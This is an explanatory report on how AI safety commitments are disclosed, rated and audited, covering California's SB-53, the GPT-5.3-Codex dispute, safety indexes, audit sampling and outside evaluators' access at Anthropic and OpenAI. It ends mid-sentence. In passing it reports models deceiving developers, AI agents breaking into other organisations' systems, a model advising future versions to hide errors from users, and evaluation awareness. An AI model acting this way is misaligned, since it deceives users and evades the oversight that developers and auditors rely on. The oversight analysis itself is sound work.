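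Under the narrower definition, an event generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars of damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Within months, this definition had left the Hugging Face breach and similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta outside the disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI afterwards asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It also supports New York's law and one in Illinois, which both have stronger requirements.

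The gap also left other officials short of information. In August 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the breach. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) refers to articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, which anyone could have read. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI Following AI Security Breach* says the coalition suspected violations of consumer protection and privacy laws. Those laws don't require a company to report on its testing.

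Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB-53, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from January 2027. As for enforcement, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law as the grounds for the November suit, and doesn't mention SB-53.

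New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's 15 days, but both start only once the company knows about the incident. Neither would have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to discover the Australian Medicare breach.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code comes closest to requiring evidence of the work itself, because a model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can therefore see what a "test" consisted of. The public sees much less, since signatories have to publish summaries of these reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Fines under the AI Act can be far larger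 than under the American laws, and a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could owe 600 million. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to say how it will use this power.

**The Hiroshima process.** The OECD opened this reporting system in February 2025, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round. It is the most open of the four because all the answers are public. But developers describe their practices in their own words and nobody audits the answers, so a reader may learn that a company tests its models but not how many it tested.

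### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A published commitment lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early attempt to use SB-53 this way. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

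This was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework seemed to require special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in its tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards were always required, and it promised to clarify it in future versions.

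Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's interpretation is plausible on safety grounds. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to sabotage its developer's research than one that can stay on task for a week. OpenAI's model also solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyber operations. The company stated its interpretation openly on launch day.

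Its evidence on autonomy is weaker. OpenAI admits that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the same system card, it writes that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also applied different standards of proof. It assumed that the model had reached the High level on cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, even its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

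The interpretation mattered so much because OpenAI could hardly have argued that it had met the stricter requirement. According to the card, OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring wouldn't have been adequate for the formal report on internal safeguards.

The Midas Project could make its case because both the framework and the system card were public, but neither document was precise enough to settle it. Settling it would have required a framework that stated the trigger unambiguously and a threshold for long-range autonomy that OpenAI had set before it tested the model. Under SB-53, a vague framework helps the company that writes it, because the attorney general has to prove that the company broke its own rules. However, the bill's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not failure to follow the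 framework, so an honest misreading might not be a complete defence.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB-53 requires so little. He said a company only has to pick its own plan, update it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

### Making figures comparable over time

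To tell whether a developer is improving, an outsider needs figures that mean the same thing in every report. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate so that people can check and compare safety commitments and track them over time. The GPT-5.3-Codex card shows how much comparability depends on small decisions. It reports four models' results on a simulated hacking exercise called Cyber Range. These are capability scores, not process indicators, but the same problems arise with both.

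OpenAI added four new scenarios to the exercise for this release, which brought the total to 15. The system card lists the results for each scenario, so a reader can calculate the scores with and without the new ones:

| Model | Passed, of the 11 older scenarios | Passed, of all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 (82%) | 9 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 (64%) | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (73%) | 8 (53%) |
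| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 (91%) | 12 (80%) |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on GPT-5.2-Codex by 18 percentage points on the older scenarios and by 27 on the full set. But someone who compared the 73% in an old report with the 80% in the new one would see an improvement of only 7 points, because the test became harder between the two reports.

**Stating the denominator** prevents some of these mistakes. OpenAI gives GPT-5.2 Thinking a combined score of 47%, but the card lists no result for that model on the four new scenarios. The 47% is 7 out of 15, with the four missing results counted as failures. Dividing by the 11 scenarios with results gives 64%. Coverage figures similarly depend on whether a developer leaves out releases for which it has no records or counts them as untested. Either choice can be defensible as long as the reader knows which one the developer made.

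**Fixed definitions** matter just as much. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions, and its score dipped. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide the model's ability. The rule is sensible, but the same model can have two quite different scores depending on whether it applies. A process indicator has the same problem when staff begin a test and abandon it halfway. The developer should decide in advance whether that counts as tested, and keep to the decision.

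Developers still have to change definitions sometimes, for example to replace tests that their models have learned to recognise or can pass easily. **A change log** records what changed, when and why, and gives the figure under both the old and the new definition for at least one period. OpenAI did some of this when it marked the new scenarios and disclosed that it had repaired a flaw, discovered during the release of GPT-5.2-Codex, in an older scenario called Leaked Token. GPT-5.2-Codex is the only one of the four models that passed Leaked Token. It may have exploited the flaw, in which case the newer model's failure isn't a step backwards. A note on whether OpenAI re-ran the older models after the repair would settle this.

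Publishing individual results also lets readers catch errors. In its commentary, OpenAI credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with solving Leaked Token, but its table lists the pass under GPT-5.2-Codex, and only the table matches the reported totals. The error is trivial, but readers could not have found it from the percentages alone.

Last, the developer must **publish the indicator on a set date, whatever the result**. Suppose a developer tests 60%, 90%, 70% and 95% of its releases in four successive quarters, and publishes only the figures it likes. Readers see 90% and 95%, and conclude that it normally tests more than nine releases in ten. The real average is about 79%, if each quarter has the same number of releases. SB-53 doesn't prevent this, because it ties public reports to the launch of a model and doesn't require a regular series of figures.

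A fixed publication date also makes a missing figure more informative. If a developer has promised to publish its coverage every 31 January, customers know the figure should exist, so a developer that withholds it can't pass for one that never calculated it. If the calculation does fail, the developer should publish the empty row with an explanation and a new date.

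## How closely do public safety ratings track actual practice?

Public safety ratings track what AI companies publish more closely than what the companies do. Raters work outside the companies, so most of their evidence comes from documents the companies wrote about themselves. Ratings are still useful because they make scattered documents comparable and show fairly reliably which promises a company hasn't made. How well a score reflects practice depends on how the rater produced it.

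### How raters arrive at a grade

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, is one of the broadest ratings. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute chose nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, news reports, published test scores and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then used this evidence to give letter grades, each in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

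Every step of a rating depends on judgement, beginning with the choice of indicators. Some of the 37 indicators concern what companies do, such as letting outsiders test a model before release, and others concern results, such as serious incidents. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could test its models diligently and still disagree with that statement.

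The institute also let reviewers decide how to weight the indicators within each domain, so one could grade mostly on outside testing and another mostly on rewards for people who report flaws. It wanted experts to use their discretion, and it concedes that this makes grades less consistent. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Small differences in the overall score therefore mean very little. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87, a gap that one reviewer could erase by slightly changing one grade. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company from D to D+, the domain average rises by $0.3/5 = 0.06$ and the overall score by $0.06/6 = 0.01$.

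### The Summer 2026 index

| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
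| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, although its table has a C.)

Risk assessment is the domain closest to a process indicator, because it covers assessments that companies carried out, not ones they only promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in this domain. Anthropic's overall lead comes from other domains, including governance, where it got a B and OpenAI got a C. The overall ranking of the top three is therefore almost useless for judging which company tests its models best.

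The four companies that didn't answer the survey took the last four places, which makes their low scores hard to interpret. The survey asked about matters that companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing policies and their financial ties to outside testers. A company that doesn't answer may have bad practices, or decent ones it hasn't disclosed. Not answering also lowers the score directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Missing answers don't explain every low score, though, since Z.ai answered the survey and still failed risk assessment.

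The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are true.

Mistral, a French company whose models anyone can download and modify, objected to its last place, saying that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, NDTV reported. The complaint is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of its models, which is very hard once users have their own copies. But it does little to justify Mistral's failure to publish the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. Testing before release arguably also matters more for an open model, because the developer can't take it back. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about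 the survey.

Security breaches provide a rough check on the grades. The reviewers considered OpenAI narrowly ahead on risk assessment, but its agents broke into Hugging Face less than six weeks after the evidence cutoff. Models from Anthropic, the overall leader, also got into other organisations' systems that year. These breaches don't prove that the ranking was wrong, because a company with no known breaches may have less capable models or may not have searched its logs.

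The reviewers' comments were more informative than grades such as OpenAI's C+. They pointed out that OpenAI's outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of such use beforehand. That was a useful warning about the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened.

### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria using only their safety frameworks. A criterion gets 0% if the framework never mentions it, 50% if the framework covers it moderately well and 100% if the treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can point to the exact line it disputes.

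Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

A more practical standard is what other AI companies have already promised. If $s_{c,i}$ is company $c$'s score on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, a company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score

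$$\sum_i w_i \max_c s_{c,i} = 54\%$$

A company that matched the best existing promises would score three times the median without inventing anything. The potential gain is largest in governance, where the best existing promises would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies mostly need to adopt them. For setting and measuring acceptable risk, the best existing promises would score only 39%, probably because good methods don't exist yet.

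The 54% figure may make the improvement look easier than it would be. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers has the best score. A company that rarely builds dangerous models gives up little by promising to halt development when a model is dangerous.

Which company ranks first also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Stelling and colleagues weight their four dimensions equally, and Anthropic leads because it scores 49% on governance, against OpenAI's 35%. On the other three dimensions, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic 29%, so OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, is third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which is a reason to read G42's scores with more care.

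The study grades written promises, so it can't show whether companies keep them or whether the promises are any good. SaferAI's first rating, in 2024, also covered system cards and research papers. The researchers dropped these because including them would favor companies that publish a lot, and because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. This made the comparison fairer but tied it less closely to what companies actually do.

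### Scoring disclosed conduct

A rater can also ask whether companies did what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether outsiders had attacked the company's model to find flaws, and scored each company on evidence published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

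This is closer to practice than a score for promises, but it is still a measure of what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies themselves had released, and a zero means that they found no sufficient evidence. In simplified form,

$$\text{score} = \text{share of commitments met} \times \text{share of those that the company documents}$$

A company that meets 90% of its commitments but publicly documents only half of those scores 45%, while one that meets 50% and documents them all scores 50%. If the published claims are true, the score is roughly the minimum share of commitments a company has met, so Apple's 13.3% is weak evidence about its actual practices.

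The problem is worst for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, although some of them may protect their weights well and prefer not to explain how. Secrecy only partly excuses the low scores, because for each security indicator at least one company had published something that earned the point. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, while its main text gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies earned at most two of the three points each, which limits the average to 10 of 48 points, or 20.8%.

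High scores can mislead too. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%, but half of them met that commitment by default because they didn't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps and didn't deduct points for contradictory ones, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter standard.

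Even yes-or-no questions left plenty of room for judgement. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and at first agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. If each had said yes at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half:

$$0.53^2 + 0.47^2 \approx 0.50$$

They therefore achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance, $(0.756 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) \approx 0.51$. The whole team settled the remaining cases by discussion, which is sensible, but a different team could have settled many of them the other way.

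The design came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, its 100 indicators cover what went into a model (such as data and compute), the model's capabilities and risks, and how people obtain and use it. It is the easiest of these ratings to interpret because it is meant to measure only disclosure. A company can raise its score by publishing an alarming test result, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model.

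### When ratings agree

Raters using different methods rank companies in a similar order, with a good deal of overlap in their results. This does not necessarily mean that they have all found the same underlying quality.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Stelling and colleagues, frameworks | Wang and colleagues, White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
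| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | Not rated | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | Not rated | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | Not rated | 8% | 43% |

Across these eight companies, the rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. But all three raters rely heavily on the companies' own publications, so a company that has a large policy team and publishes often would do well in every column even if its practices were ordinary. The agreement is good evidence that the ratings measure something consistently, but much weaker evidence that they measure safety work.

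Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute rates Meta well behind. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each rating includes. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on threat modelling and on monitoring models after release, while broader ratings also count published safety research and model cards.

### The retreat from pausing

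Ratings might improve safety even if they measure practice badly, as long as companies fear losing points. The promise to pause is a good test of this, because it is probably the most expensive promise in any safety framework. A company that keeps it may have to stop work on its most valuable product while its rivals continue.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause on their own if a model comes close to a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.2, in force by late April, separates what Anthropic will do itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It also allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk", the danger its models add to what competitors already create. The board and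 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision in which this argument plays a major role.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI made similar changes. The third version of DeepMind's framework lets it compare its risks with competitors' when deciding on a release. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases, but only if this doesn't raise the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'.

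The companies argue that a company that stops alone may achieve little. The previous version of Anthropic's policy already included this reasoning. If a rival released a similar model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would add little extra risk. Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The Frontier Model Forum has likewise warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Stelling and colleagues, discussing Anthropic's change, also report the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. This is plausible, because if a bad test result would automatically halt the company, everyone who interprets the result has a reason to find it acceptable.

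The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unconvinced. They described a "moving goalpost", and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They worried most that conditions based on what competitors do encourage a race to the bottom.

Both sides have a point. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$. If one developer stopped, the chance would fall to $1 - 0.98^4 \approx 7.8\%$, or by less if its customers moved to a more careless rival. Each company could therefore truthfully say that its own pause would remove less than two percentage points, but if all five kept going for that reason, the risk would stay at 9.6%. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause that several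 companies and countries joined, but none has offered to go first. The proposals also don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

The change cost Anthropic very little in the index. It had a C+ in the winter edition, before version 3.0, and it had a C+ and first place in the summer edition, after it. Its B- for safety frameworks was the best grade in that domain. The new policy does have features that reviewers credited, such as regular risk reports and an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company followed its own procedures. But an average lets a company make up for one important retreat with several minor improvements. If all 65 of SaferAI's criteria counted equally, which they don't, falling from a perfect score to zero on one of them would cost 1.5 percentage points. (SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is for version 2.2, so it doesn't reflect the change.)

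Anthropic explained what it was doing, but Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind also weakened their frameworks during the study, without clear justification. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to letting outside teams test its safeguards. The final version, published in August, said only that xAI "may" give outsiders unredacted documents. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds, a month after xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils that reviewed its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". SaferAI had been publishing ratings of such companies since 2024, so public scoring didn't prevent these changes, but it made them visible because the researchers held their criteria fixed and could identify which scores fell.

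Ratings may still have some deterrent effect, since the companies might have weakened their commitments further without them. But the evidence suggests that this effect is too weak to make a company keep a promise that has become burdensome.

### Do ratings change what companies do?

There is little direct evidence that public safety ratings track actual practice. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. Wang and colleagues describe Kogen's study of a 2018 index that rated telecommunication and technology companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed the rater's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index had provided clear, newsworthy information that strengthened social movements.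 This is evidence that activists found the rating useful, which could lead to pressure on companies, but it doesn't measure what the companies changed.

In AI, most of the visible improvement is in documents. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a more detailed framework. The reviewers also noted that it had run more internal and external evaluations, so its practice had improved too. But approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States gave Meta a stronger reason to act than the prospect of a D+ grade. Companies can also stop cooperating with the raters. xAI had taken part in earlier surveys but didn't answer in 2026.

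Whistleblowing allows a more direct comparison of policy with practice, because the institute looked at companies' written policies and at how they had treated people who spoke up. Meta's policy was reasonable, but it was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. The reviewers also found that track records didn't match policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. If a rating covered only policies, these companies could easily raise their scores without treating employees any better.

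A convincing study of whether ratings work would compare practices that a rater scored with similar ones that it ignored. If companies improved the scored practices more after the ratings were published, the ratings probably had an effect. The researchers would have to measure both groups using test logs, budgets and staff interviews, because published documents would show an improvement even if only the paperwork had changed.

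## Who can check the figures inside the company?

An assessor who works inside a company can check a reported figure in two ways. She can look for the record behind each case the figure counts, which catches false entries. She can also start from another trace of the work, such as the schedule of jobs on the company's computers, and look for cases the figure should include but doesn't. Readers of a system card can't do either check because they see the percentage but not the log.

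### Checking a sample of the records

Suppose a developer's test log has 1,000 entries, each stating that staff completed the full set of tests on a model version before anyone used it. In 50 of those cases, or 5%, staff actually abandoned the tests halfway. Reading every file would take months, so the auditor draws some at random. Each draw has a 95% chance of landing on a sound record, so with 59 draws

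$$P(\text{at least one misstated record}) = 1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 95\%$$

The rule of three applies here too, with records in place of surgical operations. If all 59 records are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the log is wrong. If one is wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%, and she would normally draw more records and ask what happened.

The sample size an auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the log. To detect an error rate of 5%, she needs 59 records, whether the log has a thousand entries or a million. To detect a rate of 1% with the same confidence, she needs 299. Sampling is bad at finding a single case, though. If one record in a log of 1,000 conceals a serious incident, a sample of 59 will include it about 6% of the time. The method therefore suits coverage and response times better than incident counts, where the one missing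 entry may be the most important.

All of this assumes the auditor draws from a complete list. If the company drops 40 of the 50 bad entries before handing over the log, her chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten falls to about 47%. If it drops all 50, she will find none and report a clean result. Entries can also be missing by accident, since a test that crashed may never have created one.

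To test whether the log is complete, the auditor needs a second list that the company keeps for some other reason and would find awkward to falsify. The billing records of a computing cluster are a good candidate. She can draw 59 model versions that used the cluster and look for each one in the test log. If the log omits 5% of them, she again has about a 95% chance of noticing. She also has to draw the sample herself, since 59 records that the company's staff picked would show only that the company has 59 good records. (Staff who know that she might pick any record also have a reason to keep all of them accurate.)

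A sound record still only proves that a test took place, by whatever definition of "test" the company uses.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much she has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still takes on trust |
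|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | Much of what the company says about it |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company as a whole | Less of what the company says, but the company could still deceive her |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | Fewer assumptions, though she can't yet exclude serious deception |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough evidence to rule out serious deception | Nothing that would change the conclusion |

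Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They describe the top two levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and ask the leading companies to pilot them while researchers develop the methods.

The sampling problem helps explain why the top levels are hard to reach. To rule out deception, an auditor would need lists that the company couldn't have edited. She would need to know that the records include every training run and that the model she examined is the one the company's staff and customers use. A financial auditor can ask the bank to confirm a balance, but an AI auditor often has nobody outside the company to ask. There are also too few qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want the number to grow quickly without a loss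 of quality.

An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. An auditor who confirmed in June that monitoring covered 95% of the required hours would have to check the figure again if the company moved its agents to a new system in July.

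The paper has authors at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment and stand to benefit if companies adopt its proposals. Its case for access is still sound, because an outsider without access can't do any of the checks above.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement at length, reports that they received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

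Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR has said its report will describe the scope and limits of its work and the access it had, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

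*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. The top tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organisation in it.

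Anthropic also said that outside evaluators should have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's review, which is in the lowest tier, doesn't meet Anthropic's standard because SecureBio lacks the freedom to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

### OpenAI's agreements

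OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months to look for signs that models work against their developer. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the monitoring system. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, ITPro reports.

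The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which is a fair description. The work may well make the models safer without giving outsiders a way to check anything.

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement that summer, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The terms for outside evaluators have improved since then.

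| | OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July–August | Anthropic with METR, from October | OpenAI with Apollo, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Two researchers for three weeks | Six researchers | Six researchers for four months |
| Access | Internal code and documents, on site with an escort | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
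| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
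| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI alone received the full 61 pages | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports |

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised in the six months to August, so METR doesn't need the companies' money. Apollo Research excludes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. That rule covers personal conflicts of interest, but not an organisation's wish to keep a company's cooperation.

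### Can OpenAI suppress an unfavourable finding?

Accounts differ on how much power OpenAI had over the results, partly because the terms changed. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. In the summer pilot, OpenAI could have removed an awkward passage without readers learning of the cut, as long as the passage counted as sensitive.

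The terms with Apollo are narrower. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it would look bad.

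A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off its monitoring for a weekend. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. If those records were outside the agreed access and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not reveal what the engineer said.

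OpenAI therefore can't veto Apollo's conclusions, but it can keep an unfavourable fact out of the report when the evidence is confidential or consists only of a conversation. The ban on redacting facts just because they are unfavourable is also hard to enforce, since the same fact can be both a trade secret and bad news. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic's terms are better on this point, because Anthropic and METR agreed on the redaction categories before anyone knew what METR would find.

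### Testing named claims

Apollo won't give OpenAI a general grade. It will test four specific claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

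One report will cover training incentives, and the other will cover tests, internal use and detectability. To check the first claim, about training incentives, Apollo can read the code and data, read the model's written reasoning from training, see which behaviour was rewarded, and question intermediate versions of the model. Apollo has long argued that testing only the final version comes too late, and this access lets it look earlier. One reason to do so is that OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

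Evaluation awareness can undermine the second claim. If evaluators have the white-box access that Apollo Research has called for, they can counter this by intervening in a model's internal workings during a test, as testers did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion inside the company, and the monitoring records show no attempts. If the monitoring would have caught such a model 90% of the time, the clean record lowers the probability to

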